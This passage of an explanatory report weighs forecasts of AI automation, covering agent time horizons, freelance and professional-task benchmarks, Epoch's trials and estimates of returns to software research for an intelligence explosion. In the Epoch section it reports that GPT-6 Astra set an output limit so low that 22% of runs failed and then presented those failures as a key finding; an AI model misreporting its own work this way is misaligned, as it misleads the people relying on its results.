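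He expects companies to extend this by training models in many environments where they have to work out an unfamiliar situation, learn quickly from feedback and live with the results of their mistakes. A model with enough of this practice could then join a chip manufacturer and learn the work there, even if its training had never covered that company. Patel doubted this, saying that a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do, because intelligence does not replace experience. Greenblatt answered that someone quick to learn new fields would do quite well after some time training and talking to experts.

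Greenblatt and the Mechanize founders both think that varied environments can teach a model to learn on the job. The founders expect skilled people to spend years building those environments, while Greenblatt expects AI to do much of the building. The founders also doubt that the present method will be the last one AI needs. Greenblatt thinks most fields are shallow enough for a fast learner to pick up, and his median estimate for when AI will beat people at every job is around 2033.

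### What each account predicts

| | Mechanize founders | *AI 2027* authors and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Building environments | Experts put more work into each task | AI does a growing share of the work |
| Unfamiliar jobs | Models stay unreliable until they have trained in thousands of varied environments | Models improve at most kinds of work with each generation |
| If present methods fall short | Finding a new method takes years of growth in compute and data | Automated AI research finds one much sooner |
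| Software engineers | Their work changes, but some remain until late | The leading AI company could do without its coders within a few years |

A model that could join an unfamiliar company and do as well as a good new employee after a month there would fit both explanations of how agents learn. To decide between the explanations, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the model had trained on and how much human work went into those tasks. AI companies publish very little about either.

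## How much remote work can AI agents do now?

AI agents can now do about half of well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. They score higher than people on short tasks on a desktop computer, but clients would accept their work on only about one in six freelance projects. The effects on the economy still look small. In software, agents have improved about as fast as the *AI 2027* authors expected. They do worse on work that is hard to check, as the Mechanize founders expected, but they are improving quickly there.

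### Time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then gives the agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

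Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes is an average, and its results differed greatly between tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

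The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had used 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more, and METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

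The table compares the growth with what different doubling times would have produced over the same 20 months.

| Doubling time from March 2025 | Growth by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to 2025) | 7-fold |
| 4.5 months throughout | 22-fold |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% shorter each time (the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* forecast) | 48-fold |
| METR's measurements | About 27-fold |

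The last figure is rough, because the later measurement used different tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days (4.5 months), so growth seems to have sped up since. On the accelerating curve, though, the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.5 months by now. The *AI 2027* authors gave 90% of their probability to steady or accelerating growth, so neither figure would have surprised them, though either would probably have surprised Erdil.

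The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's 27-hour horizon could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

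The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The small difference in difficulty between these shorter tasks cannot explain the recent growth in time horizons, since the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

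The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also self-contained. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Real work inside AI companies may be much harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons that their models' general test scores would imply. At 80% reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. In March, Greenblatt had estimated a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks at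 AI companies. He was mainly discussing 50% reliability, which may explain part of the difference. If the gap is as large as Naam's, the scenario was far off, even allowing for its authors' view that events would probably move more slowly.

### Large tasks that are cheap to check

Greenblatt tried much larger jobs in early 2026 and described the results in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He gave agents two software projects that would each take between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two on instructions and gave occasional reminders, and the agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program nearly beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

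The agents got this far because they could check their own work. An agent can write a large set of tests, change the program, run the tests and try again, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was already between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only 4 times as long. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

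Greenblatt distinguishes tasks an agent can check while it works from tasks that only its trainers can check. He thinks the performance gap between these two kinds is much larger than the gap between the second kind and tasks that nobody can easily check. When he tried to automate AI safety research, agents could do straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks. But they often made poor choices or rated bad work as good, and he believes this kind of judgement is improving much more slowly than their other abilities. This evidence is limited to one person's experience on software projects he did not name.

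In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Greenblatt found agents especially good at copying existing programs, the kind of practice the Mechanize founders had proposed. The founders probably would not have expected agents to do months of such work by early 2026. *AI 2027* forecast very long time horizons on the way to a superhuman coder, but it extended a single trend and did not predict such a wide gap between kinds of coding.

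### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing ordinary remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects for it in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's result on each project with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

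The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Some of the rise came from better tools. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other two.

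One project asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model behind it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A human evaluator can see this at once by opening the model. An AI judge would have passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

Time horizons predict these results badly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, and half of the freelance projects took professionals 11.5 hours or less, according to Ifeng. If that horizon had applied to the freelance projects, Opus 4.6 would have completed about half of them, but it completed only 4.2%. Success also didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents could do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving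 video game, both of which a professional can do quickly.

The low scores fit the Mechanize founders' view that agents would stay weak at work they had not practised. The sixfold rise in about nine months is closer to what the *AI 2027* authors expected. If the odds of success keep growing at that rate, agents will do half the projects by early 2027 and 90% by late 2027. That forecast is weak because it rests on two measurements made with different tools, but it should be easy to check.

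Even 90% would not mean that AI could do these professionals' jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in this index and similar tests are well defined and largely self-contained. The agent receives the brief and all the files, and doesn't have to find out what a confused client wants.

### Professional tasks and computer use

OpenAI's GDPval has shorter tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on it by early 2026. Mercor, which sells expert data to AI developers, has since built an extended version with tasks that developers have not seen.

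| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the original tasks and the highest on the extended version. Even if the new tasks are harder, that alone would not move Fable 5 from last to first, so some developers have probably trained their models on work very similar to the original tasks, which are public. Still, scores around 60% across so many occupations would have surprised Erdil more than Kokotajlo, who already thought long tasks were the models' main weakness.

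Scores also depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on expert work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%.

OSWorld-Verified tests whether agents can use ordinary software through a screen. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, it has 369 tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings, and people complete 72.4% of them. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed the top agent at 90.2% and Fable 5 at 86.0%, though Fable 5's score came from a single run. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

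Both sides expected agents to get better at using software, so neither would have been surprised. Erdil would probably consider these tasks, such as booking a flight, a small part of any job.

### Epoch's own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand three of his tasks to agents. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and estimated when an agent would succeed (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

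| Task | Result | 50% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, Ho would still rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

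The third task is about two hours of copying and formatting, which is tedious but not hard for a person. Ho linked the failure to METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work done by looking at a screen. A model with a five-hour horizon in software might manage only three minutes of such work, although the horizon for screen work was growing about as fast as the one for software.

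Epoch then ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it.

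*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that both of these newer models also fell short of the standard for an Epoch employee. These are small tests at one unusual employer, but they use work that people needed to do anyway. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at design and judgement, which is the pattern the Mechanize founders described in 2025.

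### Sudden jumps or a broad rise?

Workers would have less warning if AI went quickly from failing at a job to doing it well. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites work by METR as evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The group announced in April that its own research had overturned this view.

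On METR's curve, an agent's time horizon has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/b) for its success rate on a task to rise from 10% to 90%. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that takes just under two years (6.3 doublings) when *b* is 1 and nearly four years (12.7 doublings) when *b* is 0.5. On the Remote Labor Index, success hardly depends on a project's length, so there is no sign of agents mastering short projects before long ones.

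The Mechanize founders expected a broad, gradual rise. This would contradict *AI 2027* only if it also applied to AI research, the one field where that scenario depends on very fast progress.

### Jobs and the economy

Employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs. The number of cuts AI actually caused could be higher, because some companies do not give AI as a reason, or lower, because others may blame it for cuts they would have made anyway.

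AI's wider economic impact also looks small. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February that it remained muted, although GPT-5.2 had by then matched experts on GDPval. In October, Hong and colleagues wrote that the impact still seemed to be growing more slowly than the number of tests on which AI beats people. Both are broad judgements by researchers at the same institute.

Erdil would have predicted small effects at this stage. *AI 2027* is also largely consistent with them, since it predicted that AI would transform research before it transformed the economy.

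Agents can get better at remote work without having an economic effect, partly because somebody has to check their work. Suppose a task takes a person two hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch. With a 16% success rate, using the agent takes 2 hours 11 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task without it. The agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. At 50%, it saves half an hour on average. An agent's success rate could therefore rise from 3% to 16% with no economic benefit, and the agent could then become useful for many tasks within a year or two.

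Another reason is that jobs change. Ho gave the example of Epoch's podcast, whose hosts prepare by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions, the hosts would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups. He expected to keep his job for several years after agents could do all three of his test tasks, because he would move on to whatever they still did badly.

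## Are the returns to software research high enough for an intelligence explosion?

AI agents could transform the economy while still too unreliable for most office work, if they became good enough at AI research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI that can do this research soon produces AI that can do everything else. For that to happen, software research has to keep producing significant improvements as AI puts more and more effort into it, using roughly the same chips.

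If AI does all the research at a leading company and finds a way to run itself on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

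But improvements get harder to find, because companies have already made some of the easiest ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

### Why the threshold is 1

Forecasters usually describe this race with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

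growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computation produces. *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the same research effort improves it about 30% more slowly. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 40% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

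When AI does all the research, effort is the stock of chips, *c*, multiplied by software efficiency, so E = c × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

The chips and θ stay the same, so only the last exponent matters. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ is larger than β, and more slowly if λ is smaller. The returns to software research, *r*, are λ ÷ β, so the threshold is 1. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady rate.

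If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3 years |
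| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 10 days | 21 months |

At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a little over four and a half years, about nine times the length of the first. Nothing can become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. At 0.7, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

A lower λ makes the acceleration more gradual. If *r* is still 1.2 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 18 times as long as the first doubling. So *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly that happens also depends on λ.

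### A slowdown can begin with a burst

Even if *r* is below 1, handing research over to millions of AI workers could greatly speed it up at first. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months under human researchers, and full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast. With an *r* of 0.7, the first doubling would take about 18 days, and each later one would take 1.35 times as long as the one before. Efficiency would double eight times in about 17 months, compared with four years at the old pace. After that, progress would be slower than before automation.

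A burst like this might take AI from the expert level to well beyond it. So *AI 2027*'s forecast doesn't fail entirely if *r* is a little below 1, though the most extreme outcomes become much less likely.

### The estimates

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that an explosion will happen soon, but they helped produce some of the estimates that their opponents rely on. A year before the two founded Mechanize, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied Jones's equation to several kinds of software.

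Erdil and his co-authors got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its playing strength. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They estimated an *r* of 0.83 from 255 measurements of efficiency, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, so the chess data cannot rule out accelerating returns.

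For four other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing papers. They first assumed a 90% chance that *r* was between 0.03 and 37, a deliberately wide range, and then calculated how far the data narrowed it.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Not given (standard error 0.15) |
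| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also has some of the weakest evidence. Erdil and his co-authors based the solvers' rate of improvement on a claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had at least as much effect as better hardware. They combined this with the usual rule that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.

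Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarised the results, gave most weight to chess because the data there were best. It concluded that returns above 1 are very plausible but that the evidence is not strong. Returns to research do look unusually high in software, since comparable estimates for the whole US economy are only 0.25 to 0.32.

Later estimates have mostly been a little above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25, based on Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) updated the calculations for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

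Chan and colleagues build on those figures. Chan's co-authors include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who analysed the same question in 2025 for the research group Forethought. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

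### Who counts as a researcher?

A count of published papers is a poor measure of the effort behind today's language models. It leaves out most of the work that companies keep to themselves, and it misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the Transformer, the type of network these models are built on, uses residual connections, a technique that owed much to work on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. Because compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, they gave it two-thirds of the weight. With that weighting, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that software efficiency grew threefold a year. These figures give an *r* of about 0.95, just below the threshold.

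This method is incomplete too, because it doesn't count the research effort behind discoveries that OpenAI uses from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill think that effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly. If so, including it would lower the growth rate of total effort, and the same progress would imply a higher *r*.

The method also relies on a shortcut, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, which works only if both have been growing steadily for long enough. When Erdil and colleagues tried it on chess, they got 2.4, nearly three times their more careful estimate. An error of that size would matter far more than the difference between 0.95 and 1.

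A less obvious weakness of the chess estimate is that it measures effort by the number of tests, which take computing power to run. More AI researchers sharing the same chips could propose more changes to Stockfish, but could not necessarily test more of them. The best data therefore provide little evidence about what extra thinking alone would achieve.

### How fast is software improving?

The bigger problem is measuring software efficiency. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they usually compare how much training compute models needed to reach the same level of ability. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, they count that as a tenfold gain.

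In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho collected estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some comparisons of individual models give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise 5¹²-fold, or more than 200 million times.

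More elaborate statistical methods avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. Ho assumed in one of his own papers that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this was wrong, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. Most of the studies also leave out much of the improvement from reinforcement learning and other training done after a model has learned from text, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

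Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Eth and Davidson had already argued that the threefold figure behind many estimates of *r* was too low. The table shows how much the estimate of *r* changes with the efficiency figure if research effort grows as it did in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI figures.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied *r* |
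|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Ho's range) | 0.6 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill's assumption) | 0.95 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 2.0 |
| 50-fold (top of Ho's range) | 3.4 |

Ho's range for this one number is therefore wide enough to support either a clear slowdown or a violent acceleration.

Another problem is that most of the data measure the cost of training a model, while the feedback loop depends on the cost of running AI researchers. These costs may fall at quite different rates. The reinforcement-learning estimate measures a third quantity, the number of attempts a program needs to learn a task.

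### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments give some support to Erdil's warning that software gains depend on a model's size. A study led by Hans Gundlach, which Ho discusses, compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. With 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, the Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much training compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

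Most of this gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, so the gain kept growing as companies used more compute, even without further discoveries. If companies stopped adding chips, this source of improvement would end, however many AI researchers they had.

Estimates of *r* attribute all software progress to researchers, so they may be much too high. Ho therefore leans against a software-only explosion, although he thinks software is improving faster than most of the estimates assume. But Gundlach's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated to 100,000 times more compute. The experiments also didn't test better data or the later stages of training.

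Better data could explain much of the progress instead. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen roughly a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two are not very different in design. Companies have also learned to filter their training data, write new data with AI and train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example of the last method, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

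It is unclear what this implies for *r*. AI researchers may be able to produce better data and RL environments without more chips, so the loop could continue. But a small model that learns from a large one gains abilities that someone has already paid to develop, and it is not obvious that this method can improve the best models.

### A million weak researchers

Jones's equation adds up research effort as though researchers were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), of the research institute GovAI, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little.

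Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both.

If AI can do half of the tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited computing power would raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone, given Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because a company would spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

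Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the time research tasks take people to estimate *r* for capability at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, based mainly on earlier studies, was 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations.

Slow growth in efficiency looks more likely to prevent an explosion than AI's inability to do certain research tasks is. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew most slowly, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

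The model behind the 49% figure counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and assumes that they never run short of compute for experiments or for training new models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether extra researchers can make up for such a shortage, and got conflicting answers from two versions of the same analysis.

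### Is "about 1" a reason to worry?

Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is likely enough to prepare for now, because once it began it would move faster than governments can make policy. Their argument requires only a substantial chance that *r* is above 1, and every recent estimate leaves such a chance.

Lifland's earlier median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends on AI improving itself. The published estimates of *r* are compatible with such a short gap, but they are too uncertain to make it the most likely outcome without other evidence, such as how quickly AI is gaining research taste. They don't justify confidence that self-improvement will fizzle out either.

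Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical analysis of old data will settle the question. Economists developed the Jones equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort many times over in a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, even brilliant researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

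They propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. Others would measure how much progress comes from better data, and check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The last is the most relevant to Gundlach's result, but a full test needs a training run as big as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

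One reader of their article doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. They suggested studying the real tasks AI would have to take over, and whether AI is overcoming obstacles such as its inability to keep learning on the job. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would at least replace the guesses in calculations like the one for OpenAI.

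### How far could it go?

Even if *r* is above 1, software may get close to its limits before progress becomes dramatically faster. Erdil's definition of a software-only singularity requires progress to be ten times as fast for at least a few months. If λ is 1, that takes the following gains in efficiency, counting from when AI takes over the research.

| *r* | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed if the first doubling takes six months |
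|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2 quadrillion-fold | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1 million-fold | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2 years |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 19 months |

If efficiency were growing at Ho's rate of tenfold a year when the process began, the first doubling would take about 3.6 months. With an *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would then take one to two and a half years to become ten times as fast, which is consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimate of about a year and a half.

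Nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become, but the human brain gives one point of comparison. At Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Suppose the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Software would have to become 10,000 times as efficient before an AI could learn with as little compute as a person does. That gain would make progress nearly 80 times as fast if *r* is 1.9, but less than five times as fast if *r* is 1.2.

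AI might learn far more efficiently than people do, since the brain is not a physical limit. But there may be less room to reduce the computation needed to run AI. By Erdil's figures, an AI researcher that ran on a single H100 would already use no more computation than a brain. For a thousand such researchers to run on the same chip, each would have to use a thousandth of the computation a brain does. Research could also run short of compute for experiments long before it reached any physical limit on efficiency.

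Ho puts about a 15% chance on software becoming 100,000 times as efficient within one year, and Erdil puts a 10% chance on a software-only singularity by 2035. Tadepalli's estimate is higher, at 49%, but it has no deadline and counts any acceleration that would keep going indefinitely, including one with an *r* of 1.07, which would need a quadrillionfold gain to meet Erdil's definition. Someone could therefore accept Tadepalli's estimate and still think, as Erdil does, that a tenfold speed-up from software alone is unlikely in the next decade.

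## Would limited computing power hold AI research back?

The estimates of *r* assume that more researchers can always make research go faster. Erdil's main objection to a software-only intelligence explosion is that AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week. If it adds a million AI researchers but no chips, each researcher can run an experiment only about once every 19 years.

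The researchers can think while they wait, so the effect of limited computing power depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. Erdil expects that if the amount of thinking grew by many powers of ten while chips and data stayed about the same, any acceleration would probably fade. But he says nobody knows how far thinking can replace chips and data.

### How well can thinking replace chips?

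The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a thousand extra left shoes make no more pairs. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. When the elasticity is below 1, even an unlimited supply of one input brings only a limited gain in output if the other stays fixed.

Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula. If chips and research labour have equal weight, and each counts as 1 at today's level, then:

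research effort = [½ × chips^(1 − 1/σ) + ½ × labour^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When the elasticity, σ, is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (½ ÷ chips + ½ ÷ labour). Ten times as much labour with the same chips gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), so research effort rises about 1.8-fold. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero, leaving 1 ÷ 0.5, so research can never go more than twice as fast. When σ is 0.8, the same steps give a limit of 16 times.

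| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | No ceiling |

An elasticity of 0.5 rules out the tenfold speed-up in Erdil's definition of a software-only singularity. At 0.8, the speed-up is possible but would take about 4,000 times as much research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate an increase from thousands of researchers to at least millions. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, which would fall a little short.

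Equal weights may also overstate the possible speedup, because compute accounted for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending in Ho and Whitfill's figures. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight lowers the ceilings from 2x and 16x to 1.5x and about 5x. The *AI 2027* authors accept some limit of this kind, since unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times in their own model.

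Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below 1, self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed human staff would eventually set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. When the elasticity is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the returns to research, *r*, have to be above 2 instead of above 1 for self-improvement to keep accelerating. Most published estimates of *r* are below 2.

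### Two answers from the same companies

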